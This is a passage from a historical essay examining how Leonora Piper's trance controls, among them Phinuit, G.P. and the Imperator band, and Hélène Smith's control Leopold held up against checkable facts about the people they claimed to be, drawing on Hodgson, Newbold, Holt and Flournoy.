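Even perfect diagnoses would have been poor evidence that Phinuit had studied medicine in France. A diagnosis is a statement about the sitter, and it could have come from the same source as a dead aunt's name, whatever that source was. Lodge used the diagnoses as evidence that Piper had some abnormal way of acquiring information, not that Phinuit was a doctor. In the same passage, he called Phinuit "probably a mere name" for Piper's secondary consciousness.

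Treatment is a better test, because a doctor has to learn it. Most of the doctors who sat with Piper criticised Phinuit's prescriptions more than his diagnoses, and thought them more suitable for a herbalist. Sage replied that medicine had changed greatly since the early nineteenth century, so an old-fashioned doctor would naturally give old-fashioned advice. That is reasonable, but household medical books in the 1880s were also full of old remedies, and C. F. W. doubted that Phinuit knew more than Piper could have read in one. To tell whether Phinuit's knowledge came from training or from such a book, someone would have had to ask about treatments that a Paris-trained doctor used in 1820 and that an American household manual left out. Phinuit failed the question about couch grass, which came close to this test.

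Hodgson's experiment with plants was the most careful of the medical tests. Piper had told him that people often showed Phinuit medicinal plants and that he always named them correctly. She remembered nothing of her trances, so she must have heard this from her sitters. Hodgson obtained three medicinal plants from a friend and took care not to learn their names or uses. Phinuit examined them thoroughly but could not name any of them or say what they were for.

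Sage did not think this proved much, because few living doctors would have passed the test. He was right that it did little to disprove Phinuit's claim to be a doctor, though a man who prescribed like a herbalist might have been expected to recognize herbs. The result casts more doubt on his reported earlier successes. The person holding the plant on those occasions presumably often knew what it was, and Phinuit could no longer identify plants once Hodgson removed that source of help.

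### How he explained his failures

Phinuit almost always had an explanation ready. When Hodgson asked why he did not speak French, he answered that he had been in practice in Metz for a long time, and there were so many English people there that he had forgotten his French.

It would be strange for Phinuit to lose his French but keep the accent, even if Metz had been full of English patients. He said he was a Southern Frenchman who had trained in France, and people in Metz spoke French and German. Sage thought his explanation for losing the language was exactly the sort of childish answer that secondary personalities invent.

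Hodgson told Phinuit that the excuse was absurd and suggested a more plausible one. Phinuit could say that he had to express his thoughts through Piper's body and couldn't do so in French because she didn't know the language. Phinuit was delighted. A few days later, when someone else asked about his French, he gave Hodgson's explanation as his own.

The two explanations cannot both be true. In the first, Phinuit no longer knew French, while in the second he still knew it but Piper's brain prevented him from using it. A man describing his own experience ought to know which of these had happened to him. Phinuit dropped the first account for the second as soon as a questioner showed a preference. He was then only repeating Hodgson's idea, so his agreement gave it no extra support.

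The suggestion may still be correct, whoever thought of it first. If so, Phinuit would probably have had trouble understanding French as well as speaking it, since he heard through Piper too. That fits James's experience and the confusion over *chiendent*, but not C. F. W.'s claim that Phinuit understood everything. The suggestion does not explain Phinuit's failure with the plants, because he could have given their English names or described their uses in ordinary words.

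G. Stanley Hall and Amy Tanner, two psychologists who later tested Piper, complained that investigators accepted almost any explanation for a contradiction. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, one example was Phinuit's excuse that he was deaf and had misunderstood something.

One of Phinuit's excuses was more interesting because it led to a name that the sitter partly recognized. In November 1886 he told Miss W. that T., who had died, was dictating a letter to her and would supply the address. The address was "Miss Nellie Wilson, care David Wilson, Reading, Mass." (She changed the names for publication.) She had left Reading thirteen years earlier, before she knew T., and no longer called herself Nellie. Her cousin David had always lived in New York. When she objected, Phinuit said that T. had not been strong enough to direct the letter and that her other friends in the spirit world had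 helped, including one named Mary. Miss W. said that she had no such friend. Phinuit tried "Mary L.", then "Mary E.", and finally "Mary E. Parker". She then remembered a child of that name, apart from the initial, who had lived next door to her in Reading and had died some years after moving away.

Hyslop thought that only something supernormal could account for this. "Mary" was an easy guess, but "Parker" was not. But an old acquaintance or an old directory would be expected to give an address thirteen years out of date, and a person with access to either might also have known the neighbours. Miss W. had many sittings, so Piper had time to hear things about her. Whatever its source, the name shows that Phinuit's excuses sometimes contained real information about a sitter's life, whereas his excuses about his own life contained nothing comparable that investigators could check.

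### Hannah Wild's letter

The sealed letter that Hannah Wild left with her sister, Mrs Blodgett, was a fairer test than most. It was prompted by a message in a Boston spiritualist paper, supposedly from the sisters' dead mother, that impressed Hannah about a year before she died. At her sister's suggestion, she wrote a letter that nobody else had read and put it in a tin box. She told her sister that if she could come back and reveal what it said, it would be "like ringing the City Hall bell". A medium could not draw the answer out of anyone, because nobody living had read the letter, and everyone could agree on whether the answer was right, because the text was fixed.

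Phinuit's first attempt, the six pages about the trunk in the attic and the table-cover for "sister Ellen", was almost entirely wrong about Hannah's character as well as her possessions. Phinuit's Hannah begged her sister to wear light colours instead of mourning. The real Hannah always wore black, and had often said it would be wicked of Mrs Blodgett, who had lost a child, to stop wearing it. Yet the sitter, Piper's father-in-law, felt throughout that he was talking to Hannah's spirit, so his feeling was evidently no guide to whether the words were hers.

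When Mrs Blodgett visited Piper in person in May 1888, "Hannah" was far more convincing. She spoke of the gold chain that had belonged to their mother, gave the correct number of dead brothers, and said that her return would be "like ringing church bells". But Mrs Blodgett already knew all of this. She had the letter with her, wrapped in rubber cloth inside a bag, but when she asked where it was, "Hannah" replied that it was at home in the tin box. Sage does not say whether Mrs Blodgett had learned by then what the letter said. If she had, mind-reading failed on the letter, which was the most important test.

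Two details went slightly beyond what Mrs Blodgett knew. "Hannah" said that the bag contained her photograph, and it did, in an envelope where Mrs Blodgett had not noticed it. "Hannah" also said that she had seen her sister put a thimble in the bag. Mrs Blodgett later found it at her hotel, among things she had taken out of the bag before the sitting. Sage suggested that Mrs Blodgett had noticed the photograph unconsciously and that Phinuit had drawn the detail from her mind. The same explanation would cover the thimble, which she must have put in the bag herself. But Phinuit could just as easily have guessed both, since a photograph and a thimble were among the likeliest keepsakes of a dead sister.

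Phinuit tried again on 1 August 1888, when Hodgson gave him a lock of Hannah's hair. He first denied that it was hers, then admitted his mistake but said that somebody else must have touched it. He now dictated a completely different letter, in which Hannah explained that a disappointment in love had kept her single and turned her to religious work. Mrs Blodgett replied that this was not what her sister had written, but that it was perfectly true and had been the great grief of Hannah's life. Phinuit knew by then that Hannah had died under her maiden name, and an unhappy love affair was the conventional explanation for an unmarried woman, though Sage wondered how he could have learned of it from a lock of hair. Phinuit asked for a longer lock so that he could give the text word for word. He got one in October but failed again, and a last attempt in 1889 also failed.

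Phinuit gave one version of the letter after another, much as he had given one surname after another. Each time someone told him an answer was wrong, he gave a new one just as confidently, but the new versions came no closer to the truth. Sage wrote that Phinuit "risks being caught in the act of imposture sooner than own to his ignorance". In Hannah's case he was inventing somebody else's past, and the investigators had the real document to compare with his version.

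Mrs Blodgett concluded that she had been talking to her own mind in an external form. She was a shrewd witness, but she could be generous in judging Phinuit's statements. In June 1891 he said that Mrs Blodgett had visited an old friend of Hannah's. She replied that she had not gone in body, "but I know my mind went", and counted the statement as a success for thought-transference.

### The verdicts of 1890 and 1892

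In his part of the 1890 report, Leaf accepted that Piper's trance was genuine, but he thought Phinuit was a figment of her mind and complained of his "low moral tone". According to *Phinuit*, the Harvard geologist Nathaniel Shaler wrote to James that whatever the medium might be, "this influence is a preposterous scoundrel". Lodge and Leaf differed in their sympathies, but in 1890 neither accepted Phinuit's life story without question.

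Hodgson was harder to satisfy. By 1892 he had heard more of Phinuit's excuses than anyone and had caught him out over the plants. *On the Cosmic Relations* (Holt, 1914) quotes a later report in which Hodgson recalled having "almost insuperable objections" to the idea that the dead were communicating directly with Phinuit, at least with anything like their full personalities. Yet he was no longer sure that Phinuit was merely part of Piper.

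His doubts arose from the rest of the sittings. In one of them, Hodgson asked for a description of the face of "Q.", a woman he had known in Australia who had died in 1879. Phinuit's first description was right only in a general way. At the next sitting he described a pale, jagged spot in the brown iris of her right eye and drew it in the right place and with nearly the right shape. Hodgson had been thinking of this spot when he asked. Phinuit said that Q. was standing beside him and showing him her eye. Anyone who believed this had a reason to treat Phinuit as a real observer, even though he remembered Metz badly. But he had also said that Q. died in England, when she had died in Australia, and that mistake is hard to explain if she was with him.

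Spiritualists could answer most of the evidence against Phinuit by saying that communication was difficult. Hodgson gave the best version of this argument a few years later, after he had come to believe in spirits. He wrote that if he could leave his own body for months or years, live under quite different conditions and then return, he would probably be confused and incoherent at first, and he would be much worse in someone else's body. One should therefore expect mistakes and gaps from the dead. A communicator told him much the same thing, saying that spirits had to speak in a state like sleep.

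This hypothesis is reasonable and could explain why Phinuit forgot dates, stumbled over names and had little French, but it explains him less well than it would a newcomer. Phinuit had been speaking through Piper for years, talked fluently for an hour at a time and remembered the affairs of hundreds of sitters. If unfamiliarity with her body was the trouble, his account of himself should have become steadier with practice, but he acquired new names instead.

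The errors also point to Piper's own knowledge and habits, and to a readiness to fill gaps with something plausible. A confused Frenchman might forget the name of his college, but confusion alone would not make him put Metz where an American of the 1880s would expect it, spell his name as Hodgson had begun to spell it, or attribute an attic and a table-cover to a woman who had neither. A spiritualist can still reply that Piper's mind coloured whatever passed through it, but in that case the life story, like the signature, is no evidence that the doctor existed.

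Investigators could have made the reply testable by deciding in advance which mistakes it excused. They might have agreed, for instance, that a spirit could forget his French or his dates, but not his profession or his sister. Phinuit would then have failed on Josephine, and also on couch grass unless they counted that mistake as forgotten French. Without such an agreement, correct answers counted as evidence of a spirit, while wrong ones were blamed on the difficulty spirits had in speaking. Eleanor Sidgwick later included Phinuit's contradictions in a wider argument against the controls.

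Sage scorned Phinuit's life story but was still almost tempted to give him the benefit of the doubt, mainly because some of Piper's later controls had convinced their friends that they were who they claimed to be. Even if those controls were genuine, that would not show that a Dr Scliville had ever practised medicine in Metz.

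## Controls with famous or recent names, 1892–1905

The investigators never found anyone who had known Phinuit, but in March 1892 a new personality appeared in Piper's trances and claimed to be a man whom many people in Boston and New York remembered. The man was George Pellew, whom Hodgson called "George Pelham", or G.P., in print. Pellew had studied at Harvard, worked as a lawyer and journalist, and joined the American Society for Psychical Research, where he got to know Hodgson. According to Psi Encyclopedia, he was an atheist who died at thirty-two after falling down a flight of concrete steps. About two years before his death, he had promised Hodgson that if he died first and found himself "still existing", he would try to prove it.

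Investigators could compare what G.P. said about himself with Pellew's possessions, habits and friendships. But G.P.'s life was also easier to imitate than Phinuit's, because many of his sitters had known Pellew for years and could give away parts of his past without meaning to. Phinuit had no sitter who could have told him who Josephine was.

### The first sittings

On 22 March 1892, a little over a month after Pellew's death, Hodgson brought one of Pellew's friends to Piper without giving the friend's name. Hodgson's report calls him John Hart. Phinuit announced that "George" was there, and gave Pellew's full name, Hart's name and the names of several living friends. He said the studs Hart was wearing had once been Pellew's, which was true, as Pellew's parents had given them to Hart. G.P. asked, through Phinuit, for his friends Jim and Mary Howard to come to a sitting. He also mentioned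 talking with their fifteen-year-old daughter, Katharine, about God, space and eternity.

Hart knew most of this and might have helped Phinuit towards it. He did not know about the talk with Katharine, and neither did Hodgson, who was taking notes. A philosophical young man might well have discussed eternity with his friends' daughter, so the subject could have been guessed, but the guess would have been useless without her name and her connection with Pellew.

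The Howards came on 11 April. Holt quotes Hodgson as saying that they had taken no interest in psychical research before, and that they could not help believing they were talking to their old friend. G.P. soon took over much of Phinuit's work as a go-between. He usually wrote with Piper's hand, sometimes while Phinuit was using her voice to talk to somebody else.

### Hodgson's recognition test

At the end of April G.P. explained how hard it was to communicate, and Hodgson told him it was important that he always recognise any friend who came to a sitting. Over the next five years or so at least 150 people sat with Piper. G.P. recognised thirty of them as people Pellew had known, and he never greeted a stranger as a friend. He gave the names of the thirty "in one form or another" and, in Hodgson's judgement, treated them with the right degree of warmth.

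Nobody could pick thirty friends out of 150 people by luck. G.P. also made no false recognitions, even though Hodgson had told him that he wanted recognitions. This is striking because trance personalities tend to be suggestible. Podmore points out in *The Newer Spiritualism* (1910) that a person acting on a hypnotist's earlier suggestion may claim to know a complete stranger and give details of when and where they supposedly met.

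The test was still much weaker than it looks from the numbers. Hodgson arranged most of the sittings, attended many of them, and usually knew which sitters had been Pellew's friends. G.P. could have learned from a change in Hodgson's manner when to expect one. The friends also behaved differently from strangers, since someone who had known Pellew would naturally react when G.P. began to write. A control that waited for such a reaction before claiming an acquaintance would make few false claims. Many of the friends also knew one another, so a name that came up in one sitting could be useful in a later one. Hodgson could have avoided most of these problems by leaving the room and having someone who had never met Pellew bring the sitters in. He could also have decided in advance how close a name had to be to count as correct.

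G.P. failed to recognise only one friend, a Miss Warner. At her second sitting, on 7 January 1897, he asked who she was. She told him he used to visit her mother, but he could not place her. Hodgson then asked whether he remembered Mrs Warner. The medium's hand moved excitedly, and G.P. asked whether this was "her little daughter" and exclaimed at how she had grown.

Hodgson counted this failure in G.P.'s favour. Both he and Miss Warner knew that she had met Pellew, so a medium who read minds should have recognised her at once. The real Pellew might easily not have recognised her, because she was a child when he last saw her. This is a good argument against telepathy, but Piper could still have learned about Pellew's circle by ordinary means, and she was more likely to have heard about his adult friends than about a friend's young daughter. G.P. also identified Miss Warner only after Hodgson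 had supplied her surname and she had mentioned her mother.

### Why Hodgson came to believe

Hodgson's second report came out early in 1898, according to Hyslop's *Dr Hodgson's Second Report*. Hodgson wrote in the report that he could not "profess to have any doubt" that the chief communicators were the people they claimed to be. Psi Encyclopedia also quotes this passage.

The recognitions were central to Hodgson's change of mind because they matched Pellew's circle of friends. Piper's controls had rarely given sitters' surnames, even in good sittings, yet G.P. gave the surnames of Pellew's friends. Hodgson asked why, if Piper was reading minds, she did it so well with these thirty people and so uncertainly with the others. Mind reading could explain this, he argued, only if all Pellew's friends happened to be good at transmitting their thoughts, and only about Pellew. G.P. had also remained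 the same person for years, whether or not Pellew's friends were present, and Hodgson thought he had become more coherent with time.

Hodgson found a similar pattern among the other communicators. Small children who had died recently communicated clearly. People who had suffered long illnesses or mental disturbance were confused, even on days when others wrote without difficulty. Hodgson could see nothing in the sitters' minds to account for the difference, and wrote that "the results fit the claim."

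The cases fitted Hodgson's rule about illness partly because he adjusted it as he went along. Hart died in Naples on 2 May 1895 and appeared as a communicator two days later, but remained rather unclear for many months. Hodgson explained that, long afterwards, he had learned Hart's illness was longer and more serious than he had supposed. He admitted that he had reached the rule late, from experience and from what the communicators had told him. To test it, he would have had to use medical histories to predict, before any sittings, which of the dead would be confused.

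He also argued from experience. He had treated the messages as telepathy for several years, then got better results over several more by treating them as the work of spirits. This meant handling a communicator like a friend whose mind was wandering after an accident. The sitter should be soothing, avoid a string of questions, and remind the communicator of things that had been dear to him. This may well have improved the sittings, but the reminders also gave the control information about the communicator's past.

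Hodgson did not convince everyone in the society. In his preface to Sage, written while Hodgson was still studying Piper, Lodge reported that the members had not agreed on whether the dead communicated. They generally accepted only some kind of telepathy, an explanation Hodgson believed the G.P. case had ruled out.

### The case against G.P.

Pellew had sat with Piper in 1888, four years before he died. Holt thought this hardly mattered, since Piper would have been in a trance for most of the visit and probably never saw him. But Phinuit would have talked to him for about an hour, and Phinuit's memory for one-time visitors was remarkable. Pellew was therefore not a complete stranger to Piper's trance personality, although one sitting could not have supplied the names of thirty friends.

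She could also have read the newspapers. On 3 May a Boston evening paper reported that Hart had died in Naples, and gave the cause. Hodgson sent his assistant to arrange a sitting for the next day without telling her why. At the sitting G.P. wrote that some people were bringing a gentleman he thought he knew. As Hodgson kept asking for more, G.P. named him as "John", then "John H." and finally "Hart". "Hart" wondered whether his body would be sent to New York. Hodgson later learned that people had discussed bringing it to America, but the question would be natural after any American's death abroad. Hodgson himself mentioned the newspaper report, and he noted that a notice of another friend's death had also appeared on the morning of a sitting at which news of that friend arrived.

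G.P.'s poor Greek is harder to explain, because Pellew had known the language and G.P. said that he ought to remember it. In June 1895 William Newbold, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested him with the opening of the Lord's Prayer in Greek. Newbold and another sitter repeated the words many times and spelled them out in Greek and Roman letters. G.P. slowly arrived at "Father is in Heaven", and then, with great excitement, added the missing "our". Newbold was impressed that G.P. seemed to be working out the meaning instead of recalling the familiar English. But the Greek *pater* is almost the same in Latin, and anyone who caught that word and the one for "heaven" could guess the rest.

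Newbold then composed his own sentence, which began *ouk esti thanatos*, "there is no death", and went on to say that the souls of mortals live an immortal and blessed life. The words were simple, and the controls often expressed the same thought. G.P. failed on three successive days. He wrote *thanatos* as "fanois" and translated *ouk*, meaning "not", as "light", apparently confusing it with the Latin *lux*. On 1 July, when Hodgson was alone with Piper, her hand suddenly wrote the first three words correctly and translated them. G.P. promised to return with the rest but never did. Holt considered this success a real mystery, but by then the sitters had been repeating the sentence in front of Piper for days, and Hodgson knew what it meant.

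G.P.'s excuse was that he knew Greek well when he was away from the medium's "light", but the effort of communicating made him forget it. Phinuit had explained his lack of French in much the same way, after Hodgson suggested the explanation to him. The excuse is more plausible for G.P., who had not been speaking through Piper for as long. But it is odd that he could remember the surnames of thirty friends while communicating, but not a few words of elementary Greek.

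G.P.'s philosophy was also weaker than Pellew's. Pellew had liked to argue and was known for defending unpopular theories ingeniously. G.P. taught that the living seem to spirits like people asleep in a prison, and that a spirit must enter this "dream-life" to speak. Holt, who had known Pellew and was inclined to believe in G.P., reported that many friends thought Pellew incapable of such "twaddle". He also found G.P. more affectionate than Pellew had ever been. Newbold complained more broadly that the later communicators described the next world endlessly but showed little sign of organised thought about it.

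Pellew's relatives did not accept the likeness. His younger brother criticised the communications and made clear that the family did not believe George had survived death. But in a note of 1994–95, summarised in the catalogue of the Society for Psychical Research, James Munves pointed out factual errors in the brother's testimony that tended to discredit it. The brother also had a motive for rejecting the communications, because he wanted to dissociate his prominent family from spiritualism.

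In a longer article of 1997–98, Munves argued that Piper could have obtained all of G.P.'s information by normal means, and that personal feelings had made both Hodgson and James less critical than they should have been. He also doubted the accepted story of how Pellew died, which G.P. had confirmed. If Munves was right, the control had repeated a public error about the event that Pellew should have known better than anyone. That would be more damaging than the lost Greek, because G.P. gave the version that Piper could have heard from other people, rather than forgetting how he had died or saying that he was confused.

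An ordinary explanation of G.P. has to combine several sources of information: Pellew's visit, newspapers, gossip in a small social circle, and sitters who reacted visibly and supplied names. Together these explain most of the record fairly easily. The talk with Katharine Howard is harder to explain, because someone would have had to mention it where Piper could hear of it, and Hodgson found no sign that anyone had.

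### The spirit who could not name his guides

A control has even more to draw on when it claims to be a writer or public figure. In the summer of 1895 a "Sir Walter Scott" appeared, and Hodgson, who had been absorbed in Scott's life and letters, told him so. "Scott" took his sitters on imaginary journeys through space. He reported monkeys in the sun and visited Saturn without noticing its rings, then talked nonsense about them when somebody reminded him. He said "bonnie" once to support his claim to be Scottish. A "George Eliot" also appeared and described heaven.

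A better test involved William Stainton Moses, an English clergyman and medium who had died in 1892. Psi Encyclopedia's *William Stainton Moses* says that his communicators described themselves as a band of spirits led by "Imperator". Others were called "Rector" and "Doctor". Moses had published their messages as *Spirit Teachings*, but he kept their supposed earthly names in his private notebooks. Myers had access to these notebooks and knew the names, but Newbold and Hodgson did not know them. Newbold could therefore ask a question about a spirit's own past that had a written answer, which nobody at the sitting could give away.

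Stainton Moses's *Spirit Teachings* says that the soul takes its passions into the next life and that wicked spirits tempt the living. G.P. called this untrue, and Newbold asked him to fetch Moses to explain the contradiction. On 22 June Phinuit roared with laughter at a funny-looking man with a long beard and a caped coat. This matched Newbold's idea of Moses from portraits, but Holt found that the frontispiece of *Spirit Teachings* showed a well-tailored man with a gardenia in his buttonhole. "Moses" then wrote that he had learned better since his death and that G.P. was right. Newbold had told him which teachings were in dispute, and he withdrew those, but he insisted that everything he had said about Abraham, Moses and Jesus was true "to the letter".

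"Moses" was just as quick to take a hint about his friends. When he wrote "Spear", Newbold suggested "Speer" and then asked whether he meant the musician Charlton Speer. The medium's hand pounded with excitement, and "Moses" sent Speer his dearest love.

At the same sitting, right after the questions about evil spirits and the passions, Newbold asked for the names of the guides. "Moses" said that Rector had been a certain doctor and gave another name for the spirit called Doctor, but wanted time to think about Imperator. Two days later, with Hodgson present, "Moses" asked after the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, and soon afterwards wrote that one of his guides had also been called Wallace. He now said that this guide was Rector and that his earlier answer had been wrong. He also said that Doctor was a man he had known at college and that Imperator was "a young lady friend of mine". When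 Hodgson asked whether he was sure, he took this back and gave a man's name for Imperator, adding that he had never told it to anyone and had left it among his private papers.

Newbold withheld most of these names from print, but he reported that none of the three bore "the least semblance" of truth. In Moses's notebooks, Imperator was the Hebrew prophet Malachi, Rector was the early Christian writer Hippolytus, and Doctor was the Stoic philosopher Athenodorus. Athenodorus lived in the first century BC, so the real Moses is unlikely to have mistaken him for somebody he had met at college.

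Newbold had been moved by messages from an aunt who had died when he was a boy. She alluded to her operation by having Piper's hand press the lowest button of his waistcoat, and she seemed to want him to prove who he was by explaining a complicated family marriage. He wrote that if such evidence stood alone, he would accept that the dead were present. But he had already known about the operation and the marriage. He noted that the guides' names were the only point raised in his sitting with "Moses" that neither sitter knew, and the only one "Moses" got completely wrong. Phinuit had failed with Hannah Wild's letter under similar conditions.

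Holt suggested that a court would simply strike out Moses's contradictory statements about Imperator and judge the rest on its merits. But in these two sittings, the sitters had already said most of the rest themselves. Hodgson reported that "Moses" later gave private information that the sitters did not know but could verify. This is the best evidence in his favour, but it does not explain how he could have forgotten the spirits to whom he had devoted his life.

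### How the new controls replaced Phinuit

Hodgson urged G.P. to make "Moses" clearer, and as a result "Moses" called in his old guides, who demanded charge of the medium. "Imperator" announced that Piper was a "battered and worn" machine and that the indiscriminate experiments had to stop. He and his assistants would repair her, and in the meantime they would decide who could sit with her. According to Hodgson, Phinuit last appeared on 26 January 1897, although Psi Encyclopedia dates this a year earlier. "Rector" became the chief writer, with G.P. as his assistant until 1904.

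Under the new regime, Piper went into the trance quietly, without the old convulsions, and seemed sorry to come out of it. Hodgson and several experienced sitters also thought the messages were clearer. Imperator's rules may partly explain this, because he kept out many of the strangers who had produced the worst sittings and kept sitters about whom the trance personalities already knew a good deal. The new controls were no better than the old at describing events elsewhere. They were also bad at predicting the future, and promised that the coming war with Spain would bring the greatest spiritual growth since the birth of Christ.

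Hodgson was inclined to accept the band as real. James suspected that its members were Piper's dream-creations, existing only during the trance, and that repetition had "consolidated" them into consistent characters. He still admired Rector, who seemed like an aged, patient clergyman and spoke to sitters' troubles as if he had known about them in advance. Holt objected that Piper could not invent a wiser adviser than she was herself. But Rector had years of practice in a narrow role, and his sitters came wanting advice. Podmore thought that a hypnotised person's second personality was probably just a product of training, which is close to James's view of Rector.

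In 1926 A. W. Trethewy, who had written a book about Moses's original controls, compared them with Piper's Imperator group, which used the same names. He found that Piper's group made unreliable and unlikely statements about themselves, and that their religious teaching conflicted with that of Moses's group. He concluded that their claim to be Moses's controls was very probably false, but he did not think this proved that they came from Piper's own mind, since they might have been real spirits impersonating others.

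Trethewy's suggestion would explain the wrong names, but so would Piper's ignorance of the right ones, so he needed other evidence that a second mind was involved. His suggestion would also weaken the case for G.P., because if spirits could pose as people they had never been, one who had learned enough about Pellew could have passed Hodgson's test. In 1931 Trethewy suggested that several spirits might speak under a single name such as Imperator. The name would then not identify any particular spirit, and contradictions in what Imperator said could not count as evidence against him.

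### One control's word for another

The new controls also explained Phinuit. They said he was an inferior, earth-bound spirit who had become so confused in his first attempts to communicate that he lost his sense of who he was. This would excuse Metz, Josephine and all the surnames. They were also conceding that Phinuit's account of himself was worthless, while preserving his claim to be a spirit. "Gurney" had done something similar in 1889 when he called Phinuit eccentric but good-hearted.

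A witness who vouches for someone else should have a way of knowing the facts and a record of being right on points that others can check. Imperator's group could not establish their own identities, so they could not vouch for Phinuit's. G.P. had a much better record, but only for recognising Pellew's living friends. He admitted that he knew Moses only from meeting him in the spirit world, and he introduced him to Newbold without warning that this Moses might not know his own guides. Eleanor Sidgwick later noticed that G.P. was very anxious to vouch for the other controls, and so was the control who claimed to be Hodgson after Hodgson died in 1905.

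All of the controls spoke or wrote through Piper, so they were not independent witnesses either. During the sittings of the mid-1890s, about half a dozen of them, supposedly from different centuries and levels of education, used "evolute" as a verb where they meant "evolve". Holt thought it impossible that so many real people had shared this mistake, and he attributed it to Piper.

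## Psychologists test the controls, 1899–1911

Piper's investigators mostly wanted to know whether her controls were spirits. In Geneva, the psychologist Théodore Flournoy asked how a control had acquired its name and character. For five years he attended the séances of a medium he called Hélène Smith, and he published a book about her at the end of 1899. Her real name was Catherine Müller, according to The Public Domain Review's *From India to the Planet Mars (1900)*. In her trances she relived past lives as Marie Antoinette and as Simandini, an Arab sheik's daughter who had married a Hindu prince. She also described life on Mars and wrote in a Martian language with odd words but French grammar.

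Smith's control was "Leopold", who said he was Joseph Balsamo, the eighteenth-century Sicilian adventurer known as Count Cagliostro. She had no doubt he was real. She saw him as a solid figure who blocked her view of whatever was behind him. He sometimes stayed away for weeks when she wanted him. When he took over her body, her throat swelled into a double chin. She drew herself up, made what looked like a masonic sign, and spoke in a deep bass voice with an Italian accent.

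Nobody knew whom to compare Phinuit with, but Balsamo had left letters and a well-documented life.

### How Leopold became Cagliostro

Smith took up spiritualism in 1892, and her first guide was "Victor Hugo". On 26 August a stranger named Leopold appeared to her, dressed in black and about thirty-five years old. He said he had known her in an earlier life and did not want her to give her heart to anyone on earth. In the following months he put her to sleep against the sitters' wishes and announced, "I wish to be master of this sitting." According to the group's minutes, he once pulled her chair away, and she fell and hurt her knee. By the end of 1893 he had replaced Hugo as her guide.

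Flournoy found nothing in this behaviour that pointed to Cagliostro. He traced the identification to a Mme B., a member of the same group who had attended séances at the house of a couple named Badel, where Balsamo was one of the most frequent spirits. At a private sitting in her home, Smith had a vision of Leopold pointing at a decanter with a wand. This reminded Mme B. of a scene in a novel by Alexandre Dumas, in which Balsamo shows the future queen something in a decanter. After the sitting she showed Smith an engraving of the scene and told her that the spirit must be Balsamo. Smith replied that the spirit had called himself Leopold. Soon afterwards Leopold spelled out, through movements of the table, that his real name was Joseph Balsamo.

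Mme B. also suggested that Smith might once have been Lorenza Feliciani, Balsamo's medium in Dumas's novel. Smith believed this for several weeks, until another acquaintance told her that Dumas had invented Lorenza. She then announced through the table that she had been Marie Antoinette, and Leopold became the queen's devoted admirer. The acquaintance was wrong, because the historical Balsamo had a wife named Lorenza Feliciani. Leopold, who claimed to be Balsamo, should have been the first to point this out, but he adopted the new story.

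Flournoy compared the process with hypnosis. A hypnotised person who is told he is Napoleon immediately changes his voice, posture and even handwriting. Flournoy thought a medium could change in the same way over several years, in response to remarks that nobody noticed making. Some of these suggestions came from Flournoy himself. Leopold began spelling out messages with one of Smith's fingers instead of the whole table because Flournoy had proposed it.

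Flournoy acknowledged a weak point in his explanation. Nobody kept a record of the private sitting, so the order of events depends on what people remembered later. He also never discovered where the name Leopold came from, and he conceded that a reader could still prefer to believe that Leopold was the real Balsamo. But he had found a specific occasion on which someone gave Smith the idea that Leopold was Balsamo, and Leopold had not claimed to be him before then. The evidence that Piper had copied Phinuit from Cocke's control was less direct.

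Leopold also added himself to Smith's childhood. When she was about nine, a large dog had attacked her in the street, and a man in a long brown robe with a white cross on his chest had driven it away. In October 1895 Leopold said that he had been this man. Smith remembered the incident well and thought her rescuer was a priest or a monk. Her parents remembered her coming home frightened, but that could not show who had saved her. Leopold sometimes said that he had sent the visions of India she had begun to have as a teenager, and sometimes that they were memories of a past life.

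### Leopold compared with Balsamo

Flournoy found a facsimile of a letter from Balsamo to his wife in a volume in the Geneva public library. Leopold's handwriting was larger and more regular than Smith's, and perhaps a little closer to Balsamo's in its general firmness. But Leopold shaped individual letters differently from Balsamo, and his extravagant signature looked nothing like Balsamo's. Flournoy took these differences as evidence of Smith's honesty, since she could have consulted the same volume and copied the handwriting.

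Leopold held the pen between the thumb and index finger, while Smith held it between the index and middle fingers. When he first wrote directly with her hand, in September 1895, the two grips alternated for nearly twenty minutes before the hand settled on his. He then kept the same grip and handwriting throughout the four years Flournoy collected samples. A control could therefore have stable habits of its own without being the person it claimed to be.

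He also used old-fashioned spellings, such as *j'aurois* for *j'aurais*. Flournoy was impressed that Smith had picked these up, but he did not know whether Balsamo had used them. Even if Balsamo had, someone imitating the period could have used them too, and if he had not, that would have been evidence against Leopold being Balsamo. Some of Leopold's vocabulary was also supposed to sound old. He called a tram an *omnibus*, for example, but the French adopted that word for a public carriage in the 1820s, some thirty years after Balsamo died. A spirit might have learned it later, but he could equally have learned the word "tram".

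Leopold claimed to be Balsamo, who came from Palermo, and he spoke with an Italian accent. But he did not know Italian and turned "a deaf ear" when anyone spoke it to him. Smith had never learned the language, but she had often heard her father speak it with friends. Phinuit similarly had a French accent but knew little French.

When sitters asked Leopold about his life, he avoided the question. "Not a name, not a date, not a precise fact does he furnish," Flournoy wrote. Leopold said that he had travelled, suffered, studied and healed many people, but that he now saw things from too great a height to care about historical details. If sitters persisted, he scolded them for idle curiosity, changed the subject to morals, or admitted mysteriously that he could not answer. These evasions protected him better than talkativeness had protected Phinuit, whose stories about Metz and Josephine gave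 investigators something to compare.

Leopold did make one definite statement in a letter to Flournoy, that his parents had abandoned him "from my cradle". This does not fit Balsamo's life very well. Balsamo's father died when he was a baby, but his mother was still living in Palermo in 1787, when Goethe visited her and she gave him a letter for her son.

As a doctor, Leopold despised modern medicine. He prescribed baths of pressed grape skins for rheumatism, and coltsfoot and juniper berries in white wine for inflammation of the chest. The real Balsamo might well have recommended such things, but Smith's mother, who had nursed many people and knew the traditional remedies, recommended them too. Leopold's love for Marie Antoinette resembled Cardinal Rohan's desperate hope for the real queen's favour and the complete respect Dumas's Balsamo showed Lorenza. Flournoy said he did not know enough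 history to rule out that the real Balsamo had loved the queen, and offered to count this as evidence for something supernormal if documents ever confirmed it.

Flournoy did not think Smith was lying. He also doubted that two minds were ever active in her at once, because she seemed absent whenever Leopold wrote or spoke and came to herself as soon as he stopped. Remarks that sitters made to Leopold sometimes offended Smith days later, so the two were not fully separate. Flournoy thought a single personality was playing all the parts and, at some level, enjoying the performance. If he was right, Leopold's life story was closer to a dream than to deliberate fraud, although the comparison is imperfect because Leopold scolded people for asking questions.

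### Messages from people who had not died

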